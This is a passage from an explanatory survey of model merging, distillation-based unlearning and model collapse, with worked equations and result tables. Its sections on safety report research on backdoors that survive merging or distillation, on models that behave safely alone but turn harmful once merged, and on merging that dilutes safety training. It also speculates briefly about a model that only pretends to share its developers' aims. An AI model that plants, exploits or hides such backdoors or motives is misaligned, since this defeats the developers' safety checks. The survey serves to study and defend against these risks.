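TIES usually beat the simpler methods in the team's tests, but it fell well short of training one model on all the tasks' data:

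| Method | T5-base | T5-large | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 65.9 | 59.6 | 79.6 |
| Task arithmetic | 73.2 | 73.3 | 84.5 |
| TIES | 73.9 | 76.9 | 86.0 |
| One model trained on all the data | 83.6 | 88.1 | 93.5 |
| Separate specialists | 82.8 | 88.8 | 94.2 |

DARE, short for "drop and rescale", handles conflicts by chance. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Language Models are Super Mario*. It sets each change $\delta$ to zero with probability $p$ and divides the surviving changes by $1-p$, so the expected change stays the same:

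$$p\cdot 0+(1-p)\cdot\frac{\delta}{1-p}=\delta$$

A layer's output sums over thousands of weights, so the random errors largely cancel. With $p=0.5$, A's change to the first weight becomes either 0 or +1.6, and B's becomes either 0 or −0.8. Both changes survive a quarter of the time. With $p=0.9$, both survive at only 1% of weights, so they rarely collide. But unlike TIES, DARE has no step for choosing between the two tasks. Averaged over many random draws, the first weight still moves by $0.8-0.4=0.4$, as it would if the developer added the original task vectors.

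Using a method called DARE, Yu and colleagues could drop 90%, and sometimes 99%, of the changes that fine-tuning made to language models' weights, with little effect on performance. Merging a 13-billion-parameter maths model with one trained to follow instructions improved the maths model's result on school problems by 3.18%. DARE failed on models that had gone through further pretraining, where weights changed by up to about 0.03, compared with less than 0.002 after ordinary fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly unlocks abilities the base model already has. Gudibande and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about imitating ChatGPT.

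### Larger models and more specialists

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, tested 10,866 merged models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine subjects, using solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, and merged up to nine of the resulting specialists. For a model with $N$ parameters and $k$ specialists, the average loss followed

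$$L(N,k)=L_\infty(N)+\frac{A(N)}{k+b}$$

$L_\infty$ is the loss that the merge approaches as the number of specialists grows, $A$ sets the size of the possible gain, and $b$ is a small constant. If $b$ is zero, merging five specialists achieves $1-1/5$, or 80%, of the possible improvement over one, and merging nine achieves 89%. Larger models had a lower $L_\infty$ and needed fewer specialists to get close to it. The choice among averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE mattered less as models grew and the number of specialists rose.

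The $1/k$ comes from averaging the task vectors, each of which has a part that the specialists share and a part specific to its subject. Averaging $k$ of them keeps the shared part but divides the variance of the specific parts by $k$, and near the base model this lowers the expected loss at the same rate. A behavior that only one specialist has should therefore tend to fade as the merge includes more models.

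The merged models performed nearly as well as a model trained on all nine subjects together. Merging took almost no computing time, though that can't include the time spent training the specialist models.

Merging works much less well for models that weren't designed to be combined. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) used six methods to merge random selections from 12 public fine-tuned versions of each of four Llama and Qwen models. They tested the results on 16 general benchmarks. Only task arithmetic reliably beat both the base model and the best fine-tuned model in the merge, usually by less than 1%. TIES stayed close to the base model, partly because the chosen setting multiplied its combined weight change by only 0.1.

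In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues trained the specialists in the same way and measured loss on the subjects those specialists had learned, using public models only as a further check. Hitit and colleagues merged public models that could have been trained for overlapping or conflicting purposes, and tested the results on benchmarks of general ability. Merging thus appears to work better for specialists trained in a coordinated way than for a collection of downloaded models.

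### Merging or distilling the specialists

The Canadian company Cohere merged specialist models to build a model it described in 2025. According to Hitit and colleagues, such merged models can keep much of the specialists' ability in their own fields but don't surpass them. Merging can also produce a teacher for distillation. Hitit and colleagues cite Awasthy and colleagues, who merged models with different training objectives and then distilled the result.

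Several developers of large models now prefer to distil their specialist models into one student rather than merge their weights. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes doing this with more than ten teachers, partly to avoid the performance loss that weight merging often causes. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a programming model made from five specialists and gives a similar reason, that with conventional merging, improving one field may make another worse. *P²-MOPD* (2026) names NVIDIA as another developer that distils several specialists.

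If the specialists share a base model, however, that training may be unnecessary. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calculates the best merged weights one layer at a time. Let $W_i$ be specialist $i$'s weights in a linear layer and $x$ the inputs that reach the layer when the specialist reads its own answers. Minimising the squared difference between the merged layer's outputs and each specialist's gives

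$$W=\Big(\sum_i W_iC_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i C_i\Big)^{-1},\qquad C_i=\mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$$

Suppose the layer has a single weight, which is 1 in the first specialist and 3 in the second, and their average squared inputs are 9 and 1. The merged weight is $(1\cdot 9+3\cdot 1)/10=1.2$, whereas a plain average would be 2. The specialist with the larger average squared input has more influence on the merged weight.

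This takes only a few hundred answers from each specialist. The merged model stayed close to both specialists and was more accurate on average than either. Repetitive answers caused trouble, as they do in on-policy distillation. A few looping answers supplied a large share of the tokens, and the merged model matched its maths specialist only after the researchers removed them. The method can't replace training when teacher and student differ in size or architecture.

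Developers can also combine merging with distillation. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) merges the specialists first and starts distillation from the merged model, because it already resembles the teachers. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) studies repeated merging as a way to keep the student and teachers compatible.

### How safety training fares in a merge

Merging involves no training text, so a developer can't filter text beforehand to keep out an unwanted habit. Merging can also weaken good habits by diluting the original models' safety training.

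The simplest case is to blend an assistant with its base model. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) did this separately for Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, in proportions from 10% to 90%. Scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic output, fell as the base model's share grew and levelled off near the base model's score. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed. The paper argues that such blends add no new risk, because the base model is already public and no blend is less safe. But a blend may follow instructions better than the base model, which could make it more useful to someone with harmful aims.

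Adding skills by merging can weaken safety too. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) notes that public sites host tens of thousands of merged models, and cites work by Hammoud and colleagues in which merging skilled models into a safety-trained one made it less safe. This doesn't always happen. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) merged five task-specific models in all ten possible pairs, and the merged models complied with almost none of the plainly worded harmful requests in a standard test.

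A developer might try to restore safety by adding a model that specialises in it. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) includes such a test with Llama-3.1-8B:

| Model | Coding | Multilingual questions | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding specialist | 78.00 | 52.30 | 70.42 |
| Multilingual specialist | 69.50 | 54.25 | 84.17 |
| Safety specialist | 60.10 | 49.75 | 100.00 |
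| Merge without the safety specialist | 78.30 | 54.35 | 73.75 |
| Merge with the safety specialist | 71.60 | 53.20 | 83.33 |

Including the safety specialist raised the merged model's safety score by 9.6 points but lowered its coding score by 6.7. Even then, the merged model was slightly less safe than the multilingual specialist alone. The researchers had built the safety specialist as an attacker's model, so its perfect score was meant to help hide that.

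Related abilities can also interfere. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) used four methods to merge a version of Gemma-3-1B trained to classify harmful prompts with one trained to refuse them, and reported that refusal overwrote the ability to recognize harmful prompts.

Dilution can also hide a problem. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) used models that had been fine-tuned on bad advice in one field, such as medicine, and had begun to give harmful answers to unrelated questions as well. When the researchers merged them with models that lacked this fault, the general harmfulness faded before the bad medical advice did. A merged model could therefore pass a general safety test and still give patients dangerous advice.

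### Backdoors in one ingredient

Merging weakens ordinary backdoors because it scales down each model's weight changes. Suppose a trigger adds 5 to the logit of the attacker's chosen answer, which needs a boost of 3 to rank first. If the merge multiplies the changes by 0.3 and the effect shrinks in proportion, the boost is 1.5 and the backdoor fails.

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in *BadMerging*, using image classifiers based on models like CLIP. Existing backdoors succeeded less than 20% of the time after merging. The team then designed a backdoor to work across a range of scaling factors, and it succeeded more than 90% of the time, although only one of the merged models contained it. It could also affect tasks from other people's models. For example, a compromised classifier of everyday objects could make the merged model misclassify a speed limit sign as a stop sign.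 All the existing defences the team tried failed.

Testing each model separately may not reveal whether the merged model will be safe. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) showed, across nine language models, that an attacker can prepare models that behave safely on their own but give harmful responses up to 85.4% of the time once merged. Developers therefore need to test the merged model itself.

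Some remedies are meant to preserve safety training during the merge. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues blend the task vector of a specialist with that of a safety-trained assistant. They applied this to Llama 3 models for medicine and finance, which became safer and stayed useful in their fields. Another remedy brings in layers from a safety-trained model only where the specialist's layers have drifted from safe behaviour, which leaves more of the specialist intact.

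These methods assume that the safety-trained model is trustworthy. *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (2024) proposes a defence for developers who don't know which ingredient, if any, contains a backdoor. It restricts the merge to a subset of directions in weight space chosen with safety in mind, and the researchers tested it on CLIP image classifiers. They assume the attacker knows neither the other ingredients nor the merging method, but the attack in *BadMerging* didn't require that knowledge.

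## Distilling a model to leave something behind

Unlike a merged model, which takes on whatever is in the weights of the models it combines, a distilled student learns only from its teacher's outputs. It might therefore not pick up an ability that the teacher has but never shows. Developers could use distillation to remove dangerous knowledge from a model before releasing it.

The usual way to remove an ability from a model is unlearning. A developer fine-tunes the finished model until it fails at the unwanted task, and includes other training material to preserve the rest of its abilities. But a few steps of further fine-tuning often restore the removed ability, and anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public.

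### Why matching outputs is not enough

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) asked whether more thorough unlearning would solve the problem. They pretrained a small language model on English and Korean and treated Korean as the unwanted ability. They also trained an "oracle" on English alone, as an example of what perfect unlearning should produce. They then trained two students to match the oracle's probabilities on text in both languages, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights.

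Both students ended up behaving almost exactly like the oracle. But when the team fine-tuned them on Korean, the student with bilingual starting weights recovered the language quickly, while the one with random starting weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle did. The oracle had no Korean ability to pass on, so the faster student's advantage must have come from its own starting weights.

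A model with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose its output is $ab$ and the unwanted ability is to output 5. If unlearning sets $b$ to 0 but leaves $a$ at 5, the output is 0, the same as with $a=0.1$ and $b=0$. One gradient step on the squared error $\frac{1}{2}(ab-5)^2$, with a learning rate of 0.02, raises the output to 2.5 in the first case, because $a$ is still large, but to only 0.001 in the second.

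### Suppress, then distil

Lee and colleagues therefore combined ordinary unlearning with a fresh start:

1. **Suppress the ability.** Fine-tune the model with an existing unlearning method. The team tried three. GradDiff raises the loss on the unwanted text, MaxEnt makes the model's predictions there as uncertain as possible, and RMU disrupts the model's internal activity.
2. **Distil into random weights.** Train a new network of the same design to match the suppressed model's probabilities on the pretraining data, including the unwanted text.
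3. **Try to bring the ability back.** Fine-tune the student on the unwanted material and measure how fast it learns.

MaxEnt raised the model's loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, while its loss on English barely changed. Guessing evenly among the roughly 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary would give a loss of 12.45, so the student could learn almost nothing about Korean from this teacher.

In another task, the team removed multiplication and division from a model that could also add and subtract. MaxEnt cut accuracy on the unwanted operations from 87% to 1%, but accuracy on addition and subtraction also fell, from 88% to 80%.

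The relearning test was demanding. It ran for 500 steps, on about 8 million tokens of Korean or 2 million tokens of arithmetic. The team tried ten learning rates and counted the best result. Even the arithmetic oracle, which had never been trained on multiplication or division, reached about 50% accuracy on those operations.

The distilled student resisted relearning better than the model that had only been suppressed, with every unlearning method and on both tasks. Some students came close to the gold standard, a model trained from scratch on data without the unwanted material. Distillation worked poorly when the suppression was weak, as with RMU on arithmetic.

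To filter the data for a new model, a developer has to decide which of all its training texts are unwanted. Suppression needed labels for only about 0.01% of the data, and a developer can check the result before distilling. But distilling into random weights took about as many training steps as the original pretraining. Developers who already distil their models could add suppression with little extra work, as long as the student starts from random weights. Many students, including those distilled from DeepSeek-R1, start from pretrained models that may already have the unwanted ability.

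### Noise, cost and robustness

To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed a variant called UNDO, which damages the suppressed model instead of discarding its weights. If $\theta$ stands for those weights and $N$ for new random ones, the student starts from

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta+\alpha\beta N$$

With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, every weight shrinks to 40% of its value and gains noise 6% as large as ordinary starting weights. The undamaged suppressed model then serves as the teacher for the damaged copy. Distillation continues until the student regains at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the wanted tasks, or has gone through the pretraining data once.

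The team measured robustness on a scale from the suppressed model to the one trained on filtered data:

$$\text{robustness}=\frac{P_{\text{UNDO}}-P_{\text{suppressed}}}{P_{\text{filtered}}-P_{\text{suppressed}}}$$

$P$ is performance on the unwanted task after relearning. If the suppressed model recovers to 80%, the filtered model reaches 50%, and the UNDO student reaches 65%, the student's robustness is $(65-80)/(50-80)=0.5$.

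More damage made students more robust, but repairing them took more computation. For Korean, even $\alpha=0.2$ helped noticeably, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. The amount of noise, $\beta$, mattered much less than $\alpha$. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as training on filtered data and used 60–80% of the computation.

Reaching a robustness of 0.5 took roughly 30% of the computation needed for full retraining. A commenter on the team's online post called this "brutally expensive". The team replied that no such trade-off had existed before and that large developers could probably distil more efficiently. In the team's comparison, other methods designed to resist relearning deteriorated much more than UNDO over 500 steps.

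The results were weaker for Gemma-2-2B, a publicly available model from which the team tried to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. UNDO made the knowledge harder to relearn, but general knowledge suffered, as scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU show:

| Damage ($\alpha$) | MMLU score after repair |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

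Random guessing scores 25%, so repair failed completely at the setting that worked well for the small models. The team used $\alpha=0.25$, where some other methods achieved a similar balance between robustness and general knowledge.

Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little repair. They distilled on 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the amount used to pretrain Gemma. With $\alpha=0.6$, the small models had needed 20% to 35% of their own pretraining amounts. For Gemma, 20% would be 400 billion tokens, over 1,300 times what the team used. The explanation is plausible but needs to be tested at that scale.

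### What harmless text can reveal

Removing the unwanted material from the distillation data would be simpler than suppression, but the team found in a preliminary experiment that this can fail, because a teacher's probabilities can reveal unwanted knowledge even on harmless text.

Suppose a company has data centres in two cities, and the developer wants to hide one. A filter removes every sentence about the secret site but keeps "The company's data centre is in", followed by the public city. After the word "in", a teacher that knows both sites gives both cities a high probability, so the student learns both. Filtering did work for Korean, which rarely appears in the same context as English.

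*Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) studies an extreme case in which the teacher memorises random labels for random inputs. Although there is no general rule to learn, a student can still recover labels missing from its own training data. For a simple linear teacher, each logit gives one equation in the teacher's weights. If there are as many independent equations as weights, the student can solve for the weights and reproduce everything the teacher memorised.

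Suppressing an ability in the teacher can also leave traces of it in the student. Lee and colleagues suppressed a small model's ability to tell stories involving trees, but the student they distilled from it easily relearned the ability.

### Defensive distillation

An earlier attempt to remove a weakness by distillation failed. Image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, images with small, carefully chosen changes that cause a wrong answer. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) hoped that soft targets would make a network less sensitive to these changes. They trained a network at a high temperature, used its probabilities to train a second network of the same design at the same temperature, then ran the second at temperature 1.

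In the first results, defensive distillation cut the success rate of an existing attack from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also worked against another standard attack.

Attacks like these use the slope of the output with respect to each pixel to find the pixels that affect it most. Training at a temperature of 100 divides the logits by 100, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. The logits stay that large when the network is run at a temperature of 1.

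If the right class's logit is 5 higher than another's, the other class has a probability of about 0.7%, and small changes to the image affect it measurably. If the lead is 500, the probability is about $10^{-217}$. The computer rounds both that probability and its slope to zero, so the attack can't use the slope to choose which pixels to change. But multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change which class ranks first for any image, so the same adversarial examples still work.

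In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) divided the logits by the temperature again and made two other small changes to the attack. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of digits, changing 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average, so distillation had added no security.

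Their follow-up, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), introduced stronger attacks that succeeded every time on digits and CIFAR-10. Raising the temperature had made the old attack fail more often, but it had almost no effect on how much the new attacks had to change an image (a correlation of −0.05). Adversarial examples made for an undefended network could also fool the distilled one. Fast gradient sign, a standard attack, still failed after the logits were rescaled, which remained a puzzle. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), by the defence's inventors, acknowledged that attackers could evade it and proposed a modified version.

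Lee and colleagues tuned the learning rate to make their relearning attack stronger, but they tested no other kind of attack. They acknowledge that other ways of drawing out a hidden ability might work against UNDO.

### When backdoors survive

A student distilled on ordinary text may not inherit its teacher's backdoor. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) tested six existing backdoors that made Llama 2 models comply with harmful requests. They trained a clean Llama 2 to match each backdoored model's output probabilities on ordinary instructions, which hardly ever contained the trigger. When the trigger was present, the teachers complied with 10% to 93% of harmful requests, while the students complied with at most 5.7%.

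But clean data doesn't always remove a backdoor. De Muri and colleagues showed that a backdoor can survive if the parts of its trigger are common in the transfer data, even when the whole trigger is rare. Attacks on such students succeeded up to about 60% of the time. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) found that a backdoor in an image classifier persisted when ordinary images revealed the pattern it relied on, but could disappear when the student trained on substitute images or only some of the originals.

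Recent studies disagree about whether rare triggers transfer to students. *Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) found no transfer to Qwen, Llama or Gemma students when the training prompts contained no triggers. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, a Gemma student trained on its teacher's probabilities refused 41.5% of prompts with a rare trigger and 4% of prompts without it.

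Part of the difference may come from how the two studies measured refusal. Sumit and colleagues counted only answers that began with the exact refusal sentence from the teacher's training. *Selective Transfer* used a language model to recognise any refusal, and none of its students repeated the exact sentence. Sumit and colleagues would therefore have counted a student that had learned to refuse in different words as not refusing.

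Sumit and colleagues also trained students on 3,000 prompts, 150 of which had the trigger. For comparison, they trained other students on the same prompts without a teacher, using human answers and the fixed refusal. The table shows how much more often students refused when the prompt ended with the real trigger than when it ended with one of six similar strings.

| Student | With the backdoored teacher | Without a teacher |
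|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B | 91 points | 89 points |
| Gemma, 1B | 81 points | 77 points |
| Qwen, 0.5B | 51 points | 1 point |

Unlike Qwen, which needed the teacher, Llama and Gemma could learn the backdoor from 150 examples alone, so checking only the teacher would not have protected them.

The students' backdoors also worked at different trigger positions from their teachers'. The Gemma teachers refused 44% to 89% of prompts with the trigger in the middle, depending on the training run. Their students refused only 10% to 14% of these prompts, but 85% to 88% of those with the trigger at the end, where it had been in the students' training data. A test that put the trigger only in the middle would have missed most of the students' backdoor behavior.

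### Hidden abilities and traits that affect everything

Distillation can remove some of a teacher's properties, even though preferences can pass through lists of numbers and habits can survive filtering. Whether a property is passed on depends mainly on how often it affects the teacher's output. A preference for owls slightly changes the numbers a teacher writes in list after list. A backdoor with a rare trigger affects ordinary text very little, and thorough suppression hides an ability even on text where it would normally appear.

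*Selective Transfer* found this contrast even with number lists, which passed on almost none of the backdoor. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, Qwen3-0.6B's score rose from 50.0% to 56.3% after training on lists from a teacher that had been trained on similar questions, but fell to 47.4% with lists from an ordinary teacher.

The evidence that number lists can improve test scores is limited. On GPQA, a harder test, the advantage over the ordinary teacher was 1.5 points, or three questions out of 198, and Gemma students barely changed on ARC-Challenge. Most results came from a single training run. Number lists contain no explicit scientific facts, so students may have become better at answering multiple-choice questions without learning any science.

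The student's starting weights also matter. A student with random weights starts with no hidden abilities and avoids the pull towards the teacher's traits that comes from sharing the teacher's starting weights, but it can still learn anything the teacher's outputs reveal.

| | Student starts from the teacher's original weights | Student starts from random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ability the teacher never shows | May remain in the weights | Left behind if suppression is thorough |
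| Trait that affects all the teacher's output | Can pass even through number lists | Likely to pass only if the outputs contain hints that any model could learn |

*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* argues that robust unlearning with little compute may be impossible in today's networks because each weight supports many abilities. On this view, robust unlearning requires enough damage to the weights, but that damage doesn't guarantee success.

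The essay also suggests distilling a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. A student with random starting weights might learn the good behaviour without the hidden motive, but only if the motive leaves no trace in the teacher's outputs. A motive that subtly affected many answers could pass to the student as a preference does, and one that appeared only in certain situations could pass as a backdoor does, especially if the student learned from the teacher's full output probabilities. The author presents the idea as speculation, and the experiments with Korean and arithmetic don't test it.

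## Errors over many generations of models

A student that learns only from its teacher's outputs can miss whatever rarely appears in them. If the student then generates the training data for another model, that model can't recover what the student missed, and it may add new mistakes. Web pages now contain a lot of text generated by language models, so developers who collect training text from the web may repeat this process without meaning to.

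Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call the resulting decline model collapse. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare cases, the "tails" of the distribution. In late collapse, its output has little in common with the original data and often varies much less.

### Nine generations of a small language model

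The team fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small open model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the 64 tokens after each block. This produced an artificial data set as large as the original. They fine-tuned the next model on it, had that model write another data set, and continued for nine generations.

Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered the model's perplexity on test articles from 115 to 34 (lower is better). Training on generated text raised perplexity by 20 to 28 points, so the later models were worse than the first but still much better than the model without fine-tuning. When the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original data at each generation, perplexity stayed between roughly 32 and 42, compared with 35 to 60 without it. They also trained these models for ten passes instead of five, so the real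 data may not explain all of the difference.

Over the generations, more of the generated text consisted of sequences to which the first model assigned high probability, but some sequences also appeared that the first model would never have generated. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled account of church architecture, while the ninth-generation model listed black-tailed, white-tailed, blue-tailed, red-tailed and yellow-tailed jackrabbits. Penalising repetition didn't solve the problem and doubled the perplexity.

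### Refitting a normal distribution

A much simpler model shows why variety disappears. Draw $M$ samples from a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, draw $M$ samples from the fit, and repeat. Maximum likelihood estimates the variance as the average squared distance from the samples' own mean. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the estimate is too low on average, by a factor of $1-1/M$. After $n$ generations,

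$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_n^2]=\Big(1-\frac{1}{M}\Big)^n\sigma^2$$

With $M=100$, about 90% of the variance remains after 10 generations and 37% after 100. Rare values are affected most. In the original distribution, about one draw in 370 is at least three standard deviations from the mean. With 37% of the variance left and the mean unchanged, a value that far from the mean occurs about once in 1.4 million draws.

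Dividing by $M-1$ instead of $M$ makes the variance estimate correct on average, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks to zero. Each fit multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but gains and losses don't cancel. A rise of 50% followed by a fall of 50% leaves 75% of the original variance. A few runs with very large variance keep the average up while most runs shrink. With 100 samples, a typical run loses almost two-thirds of its variance in 100 generations.

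The fitted mean also drifts, because nothing pulls it back towards the true mean. In the version with the corrected variance, it typically drifts by one original standard deviation over 100 generations of 100 samples each. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), a critique of research on model collapse, points out that this drift, rather than the lost variety, makes the distance from the original distribution grow without limit in Shumailov and colleagues' theorem.

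*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) studies how much data would prevent collapse. In the maximum-likelihood example, no fixed number of samples per generation is enough. If the number grows from 100 to 200 to 300 and so on, 95% of the expected variance remains after 100 generations, but the variance still falls to zero eventually. If the number grows with the square of the generation, from 100 to 400 to 900 and so on, about 98% of the expected variance remains permanently.

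All these losses come from finite samples. Shumailov and colleagues identify two other sources of error. The first is that the model may be too limited to represent the data. For example, a single normal curve fitted to two distant clusters peaks between them, where there is little data. If this were the only error, it would arise only in the first generation, because later models can represent their predecessor's output exactly. The second is imperfect training. Gradient descent may favour some patterns over others even with unlimited data and a large enough network, and each generation can then add the same bias again.

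### Keeping the real data

In the experiment that kept no real data, each artificial data set replaced the one before. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this with keeping the original data and adding each generation's output to it. They trained small language models from random weights on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote these stories, so even the "real" data came from models. The table gives the loss on held-out stories (lower is better).

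| Model | First generation | Fourth, data replaced | Fourth, data accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9M | 1.82 | 2.39 | 1.74 |
| GPT-2, 9M, sampling at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 5.82 | 1.75 |
| Llama 2, 12M | 2.06 | 2.72 | 1.94 |
| Llama 2, 42M | 1.90 | 2.52 | 1.76 |
| Llama 2, 126M | 1.71 | 2.23 | 1.59 |

Sampling at a low temperature favours likely words and removes rare ones. This greatly sped up the decline when data were replaced, but the temperature hardly mattered when the original stories were kept. Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which also favours likely continuations, so their method may have made collapse worse.

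Accumulated data also meant more training, so the team checked whether quantity explained the result by replacing the stories with a purely synthetic set that grew at the same rate. GPT-2's loss still rose, to 2.18. But the improvement from accumulation doesn't show that synthetic stories are as good as real ones. In a test with a fifth of the stories, accumulation lowered the loss from 2.56 to 2.28 by the fourth generation, while training the first model on the real stories three times gave 1.99.

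Results for other kinds of data were mostly similar. A model that generates molecular structures stayed stable when data accumulated. A face generator's error still rose, though much more slowly than with replacement, and glasses and accessories largely disappeared from its output. The model could still reconstruct photographs of people wearing glasses, so it was still able to produce glasses but rarely included them in new faces.

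### Why the error stays bounded

Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove their result for linear regression, building on earlier work by Dohmatob and colleagues. Let $w^*$ be the true weights. Fitting $T$ real examples with $d$ features gives $w_1=w^*+e_1$, where $e_1$ comes from noise in the labels. If the features are independent and have equal variance, as the theorem assumes, the expected squared error is

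$$c=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. Each later generation labels the same inputs with the previous model's predictions plus new noise, so fitting that batch alone gives $w_{n-1}+e_n$. If each batch replaces the last, the errors add up and the expected squared error after $n$ generations is $nc$.

If the batches accumulate, the fit to all of them is the average of the separate fits, because every batch has the same inputs. The first $n-1$ fits average to $w_{n-1}$, so

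$$w_n=\frac{(n-1)w_{n-1}+(w_{n-1}+e_n)}{n}=w_{n-1}+\frac{e_n}{n}$$

The new noise therefore moves the model only $1/n$ as far. The noise terms are independent, so their expected squares add:

$$\mathbb{E}\|w_n-w^*\|^2=c\Big(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{n^2}\Big)<\frac{\pi^2}{6}c\approx 1.64c$$

If the developer instead discards the old data but generates $n$ times as much synthetic data, the error grows roughly as the logarithm of $n$.

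| Method | Error after 10 generations | Error after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the data | 10c | 100c |
| Replace with a growing synthetic set | 2.9c | 5.2c |
| Accumulate | 1.55c | 1.63c |
| Use only the first real batch | c | c |

Accumulation stops the error from growing without limit, but in this example the error would be lower without any synthetic data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) makes the same criticism of accumulation, citing work by Kazdan and colleagues. If the additional batches had real labels, the error would fall to $c/n$.

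### Which case is closer to practice?

Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the accumulation study, argue that replacement is unrealistic because the data already on the internet remain there after a model is trained. Developers also use larger and better-filtered data sets over time. But they don't necessarily train on everything they have. When data accumulate and each model trains on only a sample of them, test loss seems to stabilise, although at the time of the critique nobody had proved that it must.

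More worryingly, *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) shows that in a regression setting, even 1% synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving a model. It also finds that larger models can make the problem worse, though beyond a certain size they may reduce it.

This doesn't contradict the bound. Suppose a model with the wrong weights $w'$ labeled a share $s$ of an unlimited data set, and the inputs have the same distribution throughout. Linear regression then converges to $(1-s)w^*+sw'$, with a squared error of $s^2\|w'-w^*\|^2$. More data in the same proportions never removes this error, but with $s=0.01$ the error is a ten-thousandth of the labeling model's own. Whether that counts as collapse depends on the definition. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight in the literature, including any increase in error, error that grows without limit, and the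 loss of rare cases.

They also find that if each model copies the proportions in its sample, the expected number of generations before total collapse, when only one outcome remains, is proportional to the size of the data set times the entropy of the original distribution. By this estimate, with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the collapse.

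Rare cases can disappear much sooner. A case with a probability of one in a million has a 37% chance of being absent from a million samples, and if it is absent, a model that copies those samples will never produce it again. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some rare cases will be lost, with disproportionate harm to some groups of people, and say it is unclear how many or how quickly. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that performance on rare subjects deteriorates early. An average test score can hide this. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) uses measurements from one generation to estimate the chance of losing a rare case later, which could give developers a warning. The estimate assumes a fixed amount of data, some newly collected and the rest from the latest model.

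Larger experiments suggest that the kind of synthetic text matters as well as the amount. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models of up to 3 billion parameters. With large training budgets, models trained on one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Rephrased pages alone gave no such advantage. Models trained on textbook-style text did notably worse than those trained on web pages, whether it made up all of their data or two-thirds of it.

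One likely reason is that a rephrased page keeps facts and ideas from its human author, while the generator wrote the textbooks mostly from its own knowledge, starting from a few keywords. The study covered only one generation, so it can't show whether the benefit of rephrasing would last over more generations.

### What a checker adds

Developers often filter synthetic data before training on it. DeepSeek, for example, kept only correct solutions when it prepared reasoning data for R1's students. Such a check can add information that the model lacked.

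Suppose 30% of a model's answers are right, and a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 27 right ones and 7 wrong ones, so 79% of the accepted answers are right. In general,

$$\text{odds after checking}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{\text{share of right answers accepted}}{\text{share of wrong answers accepted}}$$

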